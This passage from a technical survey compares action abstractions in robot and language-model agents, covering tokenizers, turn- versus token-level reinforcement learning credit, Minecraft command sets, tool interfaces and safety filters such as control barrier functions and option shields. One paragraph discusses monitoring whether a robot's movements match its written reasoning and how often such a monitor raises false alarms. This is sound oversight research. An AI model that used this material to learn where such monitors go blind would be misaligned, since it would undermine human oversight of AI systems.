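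The two studies got different results for FAST, which beat the standard codebook in the first and trailed a similar one in the second. Li, Jangir and colleagues limited FAST to about seven tokens per chunk to match the others, while Lian and colleagues let each tokenizer use its normal number. The gap in the second study could also be chance, since each tokenizer had only 96 trials. The researchers' own tokenizer won in both studies, and neither comparison included plain binning or a real robot.

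### One policy or several layers

A designer can also omit the separate planner and train one policy to turn the full instruction into movement. Tests in simulated mazes suggest that layers help most over long distances. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues described above, HIQL, which has two levels and no model of the environment, did better in the large ant maze than every single-level method without such a model, but far worse than one of them at moving a cube. The methods also learn values in different ways, so the layers may not explain the whole difference, and none of the methods uses language.

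Lian and colleagues compared two policies that more closely resemble those of current robots. One combined the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with a separate action network taken from GR00T. The other used ActionPiece, and a model of the same family output the movement itself as tokens. The simulated tests had three levels of difficulty, and the ActionPiece policy was trained only on the easiest. The table gives average success rates over 11 groups of tasks and the rates for one group that requires long sequences of steps.

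| Policy | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Long sequences (easiest / middle / hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate action network | 76.9% | 23.5% | 12.5% | 96% / 0% / 0% |
| Same model outputs tokens | 82.2% | 42.7% | 29.5% | 99% / 0% / 0% |

A separate action network evidently does not guarantee better results. But this test only compares where the commands come from and does not include a planner that breaks the task into steps. The last column shows why such a planner might help. Both policies had almost mastered the long sequences at the easiest level but failed every attempt at the harder ones. Four other models did little better, reaching 4% at most. Lian and colleagues did not add a planner to any of these models, so it is unclear whether the policies failed to choose the right steps or failed to carry them out.

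The Astribot Team's Lumo-1 is a compromise between the two designs. A single network writes out its reasoning, which people can read and which can include the current subtask and the object's location, and then produces the movement. Lumo-1 outperformed π₀ and π₀.₅ on real robots, particularly on long tasks, but it was also trained on different data, so the written subtask may not be the reason.

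### When the layers disagree

An upper layer may command a step that the lower layer cannot perform. For example, a language model may plan to stack all the plates and carry them in one trip, although the hands can hold only two. SayCan's success estimates guarded against this, but they only work for a fixed list of skills. An upper layer that sends free-form sentences or vectors can request things nobody has tested. Google DeepMind has the upper model watch what happens, and its ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark includes tests of whether that model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help.

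Noticing failures matters because even rare ones add up over a long task. If each of the 61 actions in the dishwasher task works 99% of the time and every failure ends the task, the robot finishes in 54% of attempts. At 95% per action, it finishes in only 4%. If the upper layer notices each failure and the robot can retry the failed action once with the same chance of success, which requires that the first attempt did no lasting damage such as breaking a plate, these figures rise to 99% and 86%.

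The lower layer can also do something other than what the upper layer commanded. One cause, which Duan and colleagues describe for models trained on several robots, is a mismatch in how tokens are scaled. Suppose upward movements in one dataset range from −20 to 40 millimetres per step. Rescaling this range to run from −1 to 1 puts its midpoint, 10, at zero, so a lift of 4 millimetres becomes −0.2. A robot whose range is −30 to 30 decodes the same token as −6 millimetres and lowers its hand. The error occurs in decoding, after the model has predicted the token it learned for lifting.

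Their remedy is to encode the direction of a movement separately from its length, so that the direction needs no rescaling. In simulation, this encoding raised the success rate by 10.3 percentage points over ordinary binning when the training data came from several datasets.

A lower layer may also learn to ignore part of its command. If a cup was the only object within reach in most demonstrations of "pick up the cup", the lower layer can predict the movement from the image alone. It may then grasp whatever is in front of it, even when the subtask names something else. Writing out the subtask does not prevent this, because a model that imitates demonstrations can learn to produce plausible text and plausible movements without basing the movements on the text. The Astribot Team added a stage of reinforcement learning to make Lumo-1's movements more consistent with its reasoning. Google DeepMind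 argues that a robot's written thinking makes its decisions more transparent, but this is true only to the extent that the robot's movements follow the text.

Measuring how often the two disagree requires a reliable way to name what the robot did, and movement alone is not enough. Li, Jangir and colleagues gave a classifier the full recorded movement of the arm, and it identified the verb in the instruction for 58% of the recordings. A monitor that compared this classifier's verb with the stated one would therefore report a mismatch in about 42% of the recordings, even though they show people deliberately carrying out the task. Camera images from before and after the movement would reduce these false alarms, since they contain most of the information about the result. The monitor would also have to check which object the robot moved, because the verb is the same whether the robot picks up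 the right cup or the wrong one.

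## Software agents: tokens, turns, clicks and tool calls

The designer of a language-model agent also has to choose a level of abstraction. Suppose the office with the parcel robot also has a software agent that repairs the office's delivery-tracking program. The agent reads a bug report, searches the code, edits files and runs tests. It writes text one token at a time, and most of those tokens change nothing outside the model. The agent gets a result from the environment only after it completes a response and a program executes the command in it. Each complete response is one turn.

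When training a software agent, the designer can treat either a token or a turn as one action. The designer also chooses what the agent can do in a turn. The agent may have to click on buttons it sees in a screenshot, or it may be able to call functions or type commands into a terminal.

### The same text as two decision problems

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes both versions of the decision problem. The table shows both for a repair that takes 50 turns of 400 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

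| | Token level | Turn level |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far, including the unfinished response | The conversation up to the environment's latest reply |
| Action | The next token | The whole response |
| Transition | The token joins the text, and after the last token of a response the environment's reply joins it too | The response and the environment's reply join the text |
| Reward | Usually one number at the end | Usually one number at the end |
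| Decisions | 20,000 | 50 |
| Choices per decision | 10⁵ | (10⁵)⁴⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ |

The number of possible runs is 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ in both columns because the software agent still writes each turn token by token. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Treating turns as actions therefore rules out no behaviour and changes only how training distributes credit and limits each update. The parcel robot's room commands, by contrast, left it with far fewer policies to search.

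A turn resembles an action chunk from the environment's side, because the agent receives no new observation until the turn ends. Real tasks can be longer than the example. Zhang cites one set-up for SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

### Credit for a token or a turn

The reward for a repair usually arrives once, when the tests pass or fail. With GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit, called its advantage:

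advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If two of eight attempts succeed, every token in those two gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other six gets −0.58. If a successful attempt includes a useless search in turn 3, training makes that search more likely too.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value V of each state. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is γV(next state) − V(current state), and for the last action it is the reward minus V(current state). A token-level critic estimates V after every token, while a turn-level critic estimates it only before each turn, so all the tokens in a turn share one advantage. Suppose the estimated chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the agent finds the faulty function. With γ = 1, all 400 tokens of that turn get an advantage of 0.3.

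Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that this makes the critic's task easier. At the token level, most steps add one token that the model chose, but the step after a response can add a whole page of tool output. They think a critic trained on such different steps learns a blurred average.

As with the parcel robot, a discount factor γ that suits long decisions is far too low for short ones. With γ = 0.99, the final reward retains 61% of its value at the first of 50 turns, but almost none at the first of 20,000 tokens. Li and colleagues therefore set γ to exactly 1 for token-level PPO. Rescaling γ to the length of a token would preserve more of the reward, but a long turn would then discount it more than a short one.

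The updates differ as well. PPO limits how much the policy changes by maximising

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the advantage and r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a good action, there is nothing more to gain once r exceeds 1.2. Suppose an update makes each of the 400 tokens in a good turn 0.1% more likely. At the token level, every ratio is 1.001, so the limit has no effect. At the turn level, the ratios multiply to 1.001⁴⁰⁰ = 1.49, and the limit blocks further change to the whole turn. Some methods avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which brings the figure back to 1.001.

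### Turn-PPO

Li and colleagues compared the methods on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, and on Sokoban, a puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets. They used language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
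|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Having a critic made the biggest difference. GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed in three of the five settings, while PPO collapsed in none. Turn-level PPO improved on token-level PPO by 19% and 29% in Sokoban but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in WebShop, where the difference could easily be variation between training runs. The turn-level version needs no extra computation, since the network processes the same text either way. Some of its advantage may come from being able to use γ below 1, which Li and colleagues found helpful.

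### Updating the last turn first

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) also works with whole turns, but it uses no critic and updates later turns before earlier ones. Suppose a software agent first chooses between a database query and a file search, and then writes it. The database would give better answers, but the agent usually gets the query wrong. Updating the first turn before the second therefore steers the agent away from the database. If training improves the query-writing first, choosing the database becomes a better decision.

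SeeUPO therefore trains the last turn first and works backwards. Each attempt begins with a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average reward. After updating a turn, the method multiplies the weight by that turn's new probability divided by its old one. If a successful attempt has a weight of 0.75 and its final turn becomes 1.2 times as likely, the turn before it is trained with a weight of 0.9. An attempt counts more in training the earlier turns if the agent has become more likely to repeat its ending.

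Hu and colleagues prove that this order leads to the best policy under idealised conditions. One condition is that each turn has its own parameters, but in practice the same language model produces every turn.

They tested the method on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of function calling. GSPO is a version of GRPO that applies the update limit to whole responses. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four attempts per task, for two 14-billion-parameter models.

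| Method | AppWorld, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | AppWorld, Qwen3 | BFCL, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.8 | 25.5 | 20.2 | 40.3 |
| PPO, token level | 40.8 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO, token level | 35.5 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| GSPO, response level | 24.1 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO, turn level | 50.9 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

The coarser level alone cannot explain these gains, because GSPO did worse than GRPO on AppWorld with both models. The order of the updates mattered more. With Qwen3, updating the turns from first to last gave 56.1% on AppWorld, while a random order gave 33.3%. Scaling the advantages also mattered, as SeeUPO scored 39.9%, about the same as GRPO, when it did not divide them by their spread across the batch.

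The AppWorld percentages are consistent with a test set of only 57 tasks, but SeeUPO's 23-point lead over GRPO is unlikely to be due to chance. SeeUPO's training steps took about 1.5 times as long as those of the other methods, but it used half as many processors as PPO, which also has to train a critic.

### Interaction chunks in ROME

ROME is an open model for programming and other tool use. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), divides each attempt into "interaction chunks". A chunk runs from one exchange with the environment to the next and usually ends in a tool call, so it is nearly the same as a turn. Every token in a chunk gets the same weight:

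weight = γ^(number of chunks still to come) × final reward

With γ = 0.95 and 50 chunks, the last chunk gets the full reward and the first gets 8% of it. According to the report, this suppresses failed early attempts, such as invalid tool calls. But the formula depends only on a chunk's position, so if the agent finds the fault in turn 2 and spends the remaining turns on routine edits, the discovery gets less credit than the edits.

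Another part of the method can find such decisive chunks by restarting the agent from different points along a successful run. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of attempts that start just after chunk 2 but in only 10% of those that start just before it. Chunk 2 then contains something the agent cannot yet do reliably, and training can concentrate there.

This kind of test requires the same starting conditions each time. Zhang points out that feeding the old text back to the model does not restore the files, web pages or other parts of the environment. Zhang also proves that if something unrecorded influenced both the action and the result, the text, actions and rewards from past runs may not show even whether the action helped or hurt.

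On a small set of training tasks, chunk-level training was more stable than the token-level baseline and reached higher success rates, but the report shows this only as curves. ROME solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and 24.7% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a terminal. Those scores also reflect additional pretraining and over a million recorded runs, so they do not measure the effect of chunk-level training alone.

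### The case for finer credit

A turn can contain a long stretch of reasoning and a very short command. The command `rm -r build` deletes a folder of temporary files, but with the wrong folder name it could destroy the project. Turn-level credit assignment gives that wrong name the same credit as hundreds of harmless words in the turn.

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance in Sokoban. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote about 200 tokens per response, and only 4% of them belonged to the move. If all tokens count equally, the reasoning accounts for 96% of the training signal.

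ActFocus gives reasoning tokens a weight below 1 and command tokens a weight above 1, with the highest weights where a frozen copy of the model was most uncertain. If 8 of 200 tokens form the command and reasoning tokens have a weight of 0.1, the command's share of the total weight rises from 4% to about 29%, before the extra weight for uncertainty.

The table gives success rates in percent at the end of PPO training. FrozenLake is a grid in which the agent has to avoid holes, and the WebShop figures count only exact purchases.

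| Task and model size | Equal weights | ActFocus |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 26.2 | 37.5 |
| FrozenLake, 3B | 16.6 | 27.0 |
| WebShop, 3B | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | 81.2 | 95.7 |
| Sudoku, 0.5B | 16.2 | 81.4 |

He, Zhu and colleagues also found that the puzzles the model solved only some of the time tended to be those where it was uncertain about command tokens (a correlation of 0.54). They found no such relationship for uncertainty about reasoning tokens. The reasoning still matters, because it largely determines which command the model writes. Perhaps many different wordings lead to the same move, so rewarding one of them teaches the model little.

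Turn-level and token-level credit can also be combined. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first calculate whether a turn helped and then distribute that result among its tokens, with separate discount factors for turns and tokens. They report higher success rates for an agent trained this way, but they also rewarded the agent for describing its surroundings correctly, so the gain may come from either change.

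### Five kinds of command in Minecraft

The methods above change how an agent learns from its commands, while *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares different sets of commands on more than 800 tasks in the video game Minecraft. All the agents started from the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and learned by imitating recordings of human players, without reinforcement learning.

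One agent wrote keyboard and mouse commands as text. The other four gave higher-level commands to a smaller network, which produced the key presses and mouse movements. The table gives average success rates in percent. World tasks involve moving around and gathering materials, and menu tasks involve crafting items on an inventory screen.

| Command | Example | World | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
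| Keyboard and mouse | Hold W and move the mouse 4 units right | 27.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
| Motion | "Go forward, turn left" | 27.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Located target | "Mine the oak log at pixel (100, 200)" | 37.1 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| Skill | "Chop down trees" | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Learned code | One of 15,000 codes | 24.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 |

Located targets worked best in the world and in combat, where the agent can usually point to the relevant object. When that object is off-screen, the agent has to fall back on a general "explore" command. Keyboard and mouse commands were far better for menus, which require the agent to move items between small slots. The motion agent had no way to specify a slot and never completed a menu task.

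The ranking sometimes reversed on individual tasks. The motion agent almost always succeeded in killing a sheep, and the skill agent chopped down trees in 95% of attempts despite its poor average.

The agents differed in more than their commands. Each kind of high-level command had its own lower network, so the skill agent may have done poorly because its network was weak, not because skills are a bad level of abstraction. The keyboard-and-mouse agent also trained on more than twice as many tokens as the high-level agents.

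High-level commands saved time because the large model did not have to write every key press. The located-target agent processed 5.6 game frames per second, compared with 1.4 for the keyboard-and-mouse agent.

Wang, Li and colleagues then trained a single model, also called OpenHA, on several kinds of command. It can write a motion or a located target as an intermediate step before the key presses. In their main results, it succeeded in 30.1% of world, 32.5% of menu and 31.9% of combat tasks. Its success rates were the most even across the three categories, although the located-target agent did better on world tasks.

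It is less clear whether writing the intermediate step helps by itself. The paper's tables disagree on the combat result for a model trained only on motions followed by key presses. One gives 25.6%, while another gives 15.8% and lists 25.6% as OpenHA's result. Both figures are well above the 4.3% of the agent that sent its motions to a separate network. For located targets, the single-purpose model scores 14.8% in the second table, below the 26.5% of the agent with a separate network.

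### Choosing the level at each step

The best level can also change within a task. To make a wooden pickaxe, a player has to find a tree, aim at its trunk and arrange planks on a crafting grid. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called CrossHA that was trained to choose between raw commands, motions and located targets at every step.

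The training had three stages:

1. The model learned to write all the kinds of command by imitating recorded players.
2. It then practised single steps by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward of 1 if its command translated into the same key presses and mouse movements as the recorded player's, whichever kind of command it used. This taught it which kind worked most reliably in each situation.
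3. Finally, it played 30 complete tasks. It earned a reward for success, minus a small penalty for each token it wrote, so it had a reason to prefer short commands where they worked.

He, Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train agents that had only one kind of command. The table gives success rates in percent on the 30 training tasks and on tasks not used in this stage.

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks | New: mining | New: combat | New: crafting |
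|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw commands | 70.1 | 42.4 | 28.9 | 28.4 | 69.8 |
| Located targets | 52.6 | 39.4 | 27.2 | 33.9 | 57.2 |
| Motions | 61.9 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 26.8 | 49.0 |
| CrossHA without stage 2 | 54.5 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 22.2 | 58.0 |
| CrossHA | 68.8 | 49.1 | 40.0 | 28.4 | 78.8 |

CrossHA, which has several kinds of command, did best on new tasks. Without the training stage that taught it to choose between them, it did no better than the agents with one kind.

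Most of CrossHA's lead came from crafting. The motion agent was slightly better at mining, and the located-target agent was better in combat. A designer who picked the best single-command agent for each of the three categories would average 48.4%, almost the same as CrossHA's 49.1%. CrossHA may therefore help mainly by removing the need to make that choice, rather than by switching within a task.

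Another table in the paper gives CrossHA an overall score of 54.6%, entirely because it lists 45.1% for combat instead of 28.4%. The paper does not explain the difference. It is also unclear how the motion agent completed 49% of the crafting tasks when the one in OpenHA completed none. It may have had a wider set of commands.

### Clicks and programming interfaces

Agents that use ordinary computers face a similar choice. To move a meeting to three o'clock, an agent can look at a screenshot, click on the calendar, find the meeting and type the new time. With a programming interface (API), it can send the meeting's name and the new time in one function call. The agent then has fewer chances to fail because it takes fewer actions, as in the dishwasher task.

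An API, however, can only do what its developers built it to do. In an example from He, Wang and colleagues, an agent reads web pages through a function call. If a page requires a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, the call fails, and the agent has to work with the page on the screen.

Experiments support giving agents both browser and API access. Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. An agent that used only the browser completed 14.8% of the tasks, one that called APIs completed 29.2%, and one that could do both completed 38.9%.

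*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 158 ready-made tools for common desktop programs in addition to the mouse and keyboard. The success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps per task, while Claude 4 Sonnet's rose only from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. The stronger agent apparently needed the tools less, but the different step limits make this uncertain, because a tool that replaces ten clicks helps an agent with 15 steps more than one with 50. Even the agents that used the tools most did so in only about a third of the cases where the tools would have helped, so the results may understate what the tools could do.

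### From special commands to a plain shell

The usual low-level interface for coding agents is a shell, the program that runs commands typed into a terminal. In 2024, language models used it rather badly. They printed entire files when a few lines were enough, and failed to detect when their edits broke the code.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) designed commands to prevent such mistakes. One command displayed 100 lines of a file at a time, another summarised search results, and an editing command rejected changes that broke the program's syntax. On 300 problems from SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with these commands and 11% with a plain shell.

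The agent's score depended on the details of the commands. Without the editing command, it solved 10.3%. Displaying whole files instead of 100 lines reduced the score to 12.7%. With a search command that showed results one at a time, the agent solved 12.0%, less than the 15.7% it solved with no special search command, because it tended to go through every result. A poor high-level command can therefore be worse than none, as is also true of badly matched options.

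In 2025, some of the same researchers released mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell. By the end of that year, it had solved 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported 76% for the same model with its own set-up, so a more elaborate interface could have added at most a few points. These percentages are not comparable with those from 2024, because SWE-bench Verified contains different problems. The problems come from public projects, so models may also have seen some of the solutions in training.

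### What stronger models still need

Stronger models seem to need less protection from their own mistakes. A model that rarely makes syntax errors gains little from an editor that checks for them. Training on a task can similarly reduce the need for higher-level commands. In Minecraft, when agents only imitated players, commands that specified a target's location beat keyboard and mouse commands in two of three task categories. After reinforcement learning, the agent using keyboard and mouse commands had a higher average on new tasks than either agent restricted to one kind of higher-level command.

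A shell command can be very high-level. An agent can write a short program in one turn that changes 200 files, while the same work with a mouse could take over a thousand clicks. So the success of the plain shell does not show that low-level commands are enough. Strong coding models can do without commands designed for their weaknesses, but they still need to be able to do a lot in one turn.

An interface also determines what an agent can observe. If a screenshot shows 40 rows of a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows, even a perfect model has to scroll through 250 screens to read them all. A function that returns the whole table, or searches it, saves those steps.

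## Blocking unsafe commands at each level

A program can enforce a safety rule only at a level where it can observe what the rule refers to. Suppose the parcel robot must never press on anything with more than 50 newtons and must never hand a knife to a child. The program cannot check the force limit using only the command "hand over the knife", which doesn't specify a force, or check the knife rule using only a list of motor voltages, which doesn't identify the object or the person receiving it.

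| Rule | What the checker has to know | Command it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each joint below its torque limit | The torque | Motor command |
| Stop before the wall | Distance, speed, strength of the brakes | Torque or speed |
| Stay away from the stairs | Position, where each move leads | Single move or option |
| Never hand a knife to a child | Which object, which person | Step of a plan |

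A robot therefore needs checks at several levels. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes such a design for Google DeepMind's robots, in which the robot reasons about an instruction's meaning at the top level and avoids collisions at the bottom level.

### Filtering motor commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command only when it would break a rule. Engineers often build one from a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define with a function h of the robot's physical state. The value of h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the filter accepts a command only if

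dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot may approach the danger, but it has to do so more and more slowly, so h never falls below zero. If the policy's command u₀ violates the inequality, the filter replaces it with the permitted command u that minimises ½‖u − u₀‖², which is the closest one.

Suppose the parcel robot drives towards a wall at speed v, the wall is d metres away, and the brakes can slow the robot by b metres per second every second. Its braking distance is v²/(2b), so a suitable function is

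h = d − v²/(2b)

If the policy commands an acceleration a, then dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the inequality becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With v = 1, b = 2.5 and α = 2, the braking distance is 0.2 metres and the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 | 1.5 m/s² |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 | −1.0 m/s² |
| 0.2 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² (full braking) |

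If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.5 when the wall is a metre away, the filter passes the command on unchanged. At half a metre, it replaces the same command with −1.0. A larger α would make the robot brake later and harder.

The choice of h depends on the level of the command. If h were only the distance d, then dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so a filter on accelerations would have nothing to adjust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) says that, in general, the inequality has to depend directly on the command being filtered, or the designer needs a more elaborate barrier. For a policy that commands speeds, h = d works and gives the limit v ≤ αd, if the controller below can change the speed almost instantly.

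Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state and satisfies the inequality stays safe. If a small error pushes it out of the safe set, satisfying the same inequality brings it back. The proof assumes an accurate model of the robot. On a wet floor, the filter may command braking that the wheels can't deliver. If a person steps out 10 centimetres ahead, h is negative before the filter can act.

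A filter can also conflict with the task. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) use cruise control as an example. The driver sets a speed, but the car ahead is slower. Their controller treats the safe distance as a hard limit and the set speed as a preference, so it keeps the car below the set speed whenever the two conflict.

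### What a filter does to the policy above it

A filter that works perfectly can still make the robot fail at its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter on a real Panda arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. Two vision-language-action models, each trained on 200 demonstrations per task, controlled the arm.

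The ordinary policies hit the obstacle in every run without the filter, and no run with the filter had a collision. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 20 runs that completed the task. All the completed runs in the first column also included a collision.

| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied demonstrations | Filter, demonstrations of avoiding obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
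| π₀.₅, sponge | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π₀.₅, drawer | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The filter pushed the arm off the path the demonstrators had taken, and from there the policy often couldn't continue. Huang and colleagues fixed this by replacing three quarters of the demonstrations with the same number of more varied ones, for example with the arm curving left or right although nothing was in its way.

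The π₀.₅ policies trained on varied demonstrations still needed the filter. When the researchers switched it off, these policies avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 50% of those with unfamiliar ones.

This filter also depends on a higher level. A vision model picks out the obstacle in the camera image, and the filter then stops an ellipsoid around the hand from overlapping one around the obstacle. If the vision model misses the obstacle, the inequality doesn't prevent the hand from hitting it. The elbow has no ellipsoid, so it could still hit something.

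### Shields over single moves

When the policy chooses among a few separate moves, there is no "closest" command to switch to. A shield instead removes unsafe moves from the list or makes them less likely. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, describe both kinds. Early shields blocked every move that could lead to a violation later, which required a complete model of the environment. A probabilistic logic shield needs no such model. It uses written rules and sensor readings to calculate the probability that a move is safe, and then reweights the policy:

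new probability of a = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) · π(a′ | s)

where the sum runs over all moves a′. Suppose the parcel robot's policy gives probabilities of 0.7 to driving forward, 0.2 to turning left and 0.1 to stopping, and the chances that these moves are safe are 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The products are 0.07, 0.18 and 0.10, so the new probabilities are 0.20, 0.51 and 0.29.

Driving forward is now less likely but still possible. If the policy had given driving forward a probability of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, the robot would still drive forward 91% of the time. Reweighting therefore protects least when the policy gives an unsafe action a very high probability, unless the rules give that action a safety of exactly zero.

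### Why a check on the next step is not enough

Small risks add up, as in the dishwasher task. If each step is safe with a probability of 0.999 and the steps are independent, the probability that 1,000 steps are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37. To raise that to 0.99, each step must be safe with a probability of about 0.99999.

A one-step shield barely distinguishes between small per-step risks, even when they lead to very different risks over a long route. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes of 1,000 steps. The probability of staying safe at each step is 0.999 on the first route and 0.99999 on the second. If the policy initially gives both routes equal probability, reweighting by the safety of the first step alone changes their probabilities to 49.98% and 50.02%. Reweighting by the safety of the whole route gives 27% and 73%.

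A step can also be safe in itself but leave the robot with no safe choice later. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light and is too close to stop when the light turns red.

### Learning whether a whole option is safe

Ascari and colleagues therefore apply the shield to options. They define the safety of an option o in state s as the probability that every step is safe until the option ends:

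P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)) ]

Here a is the option's next move, s′ is the state it leads to, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. E averages over the possible moves and next states. Suppose the next move is safe with probability 0.99, the option then ends with probability 0.2, and, if it continues, the rest of it is safe with probability 0.9. The option's safety is then 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91.

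The agent can learn this number without a model of the environment. After each step, it moves its estimate for s towards the value on the right-hand side, using the state it reached and its current estimate for that state. A network called the safety critic stores the estimates. The estimates don't depend on the upper policy, so the agent can learn them from any earlier trips with the same options.

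The tests used LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had to reach a fixed goal. Each of its four options took it to the next intersection in one direction. In half of the episodes, school was in session and pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The larger map, 43 by 43 cells, also had a military zone that was always forbidden. An episode ended at the first violation.

On the larger map, an agent that learned its critic during training had 87% fewer violations than the same kind of agent without a shield, and 83% fewer than an agent trained with a penalty that adjusts automatically to keep violations below a limit. Those two agents, which also chose among options, were the only others that learned to reach the goal consistently. An agent with a critic trained beforehand had close to zero violations, but training that critic required a separate phase of experience.

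A low number of violations does not by itself indicate a good policy. An agent with the one-step shield also had few violations on the larger map, but it never learned to reach the goal. Agents given a fixed penalty for each violation never learned to reach it either, at any of the six penalty sizes tested. The one-step shield may not have caused its agent's failure, since an unshielded agent that chose single moves also failed.

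The smaller map gives a better comparison because all the agents learned to reach the goal there. In 30% of steps, the agent had to repeat its previous move, which made late braking dangerous. The option shield had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when it learned its critic during training, and 98% fewer with a critic trained beforehand. Part of this difference may come from using options, rather than from shielding them.

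These results assume that the safety rules are correct, that the sensors are noise-free, and that someone has already supplied the options. The probability covers only the time until the option ends, so an option can be completely safe while it runs and still end at an intersection from which every continuation is dangerous. Because the shield acts only when the agent chooses an option, it can't block a hazard that appears later, while the option is running.

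### Hazards inside a coarse state

The critic in LogiCity received the agent's position and whether school was in session. Without the school information, it would have averaged over both cases. An option that is safe when school is out but certain to meet pedestrians when school is in session would always get a safety of about 0.5. Even with perfect rules and sensors, the shield would then be too cautious when school is out and too permissive when it is in session.

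Grouping positions into one state can hide a hazard in the same way. Suppose the state "corridor" covers 20 positions, one of them at the top of a staircase. If the model averages over the group, the corridor counts as 95% safe, and no check on that state can detect when the robot reaches the edge.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, rule this out by assuming that states share a group only if they have the same safety labels, so "at the edge" can never merge with "not at the edge". Their method learns a small model of a continuous environment so that standard verification software can check a policy on it. They bound how far the small model's predictions, including the discounted probability of reaching a failure state, can differ from the real values. But the bounds use errors averaged over the states the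 policy visits, so a rarely visited staircase barely affects them, as in the bound of Mustakim and Lehnert.

A cautious designer can also treat a whole group as unsafe if any state in it is. The robot then never falls, but it can't use the corridor at all. If the corridor takes 20 seconds and the detour takes 50, the discounted value of a delivery reward of 1 falls from 0.82 to 0.61, at a discount of 0.99 per second. If there is no detour, the robot never delivers anything. Splitting off "near the stairs" as a separate state avoids most of this loss, but someone has to know that the stairs matter.

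### Checking plans in words

The knife rule needs a check on the meaning of a command. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired harmless tasks with dangerous ones that require the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained π₀ only on harmless tasks and ran it on a real arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby. It completed 46% of the harmless tasks and 40% of the dangerous ones. For the handovers, the figures were 89% and 82%. A collision filter would not have blocked the dangerous tasks, because nothing was wrong with the movement.

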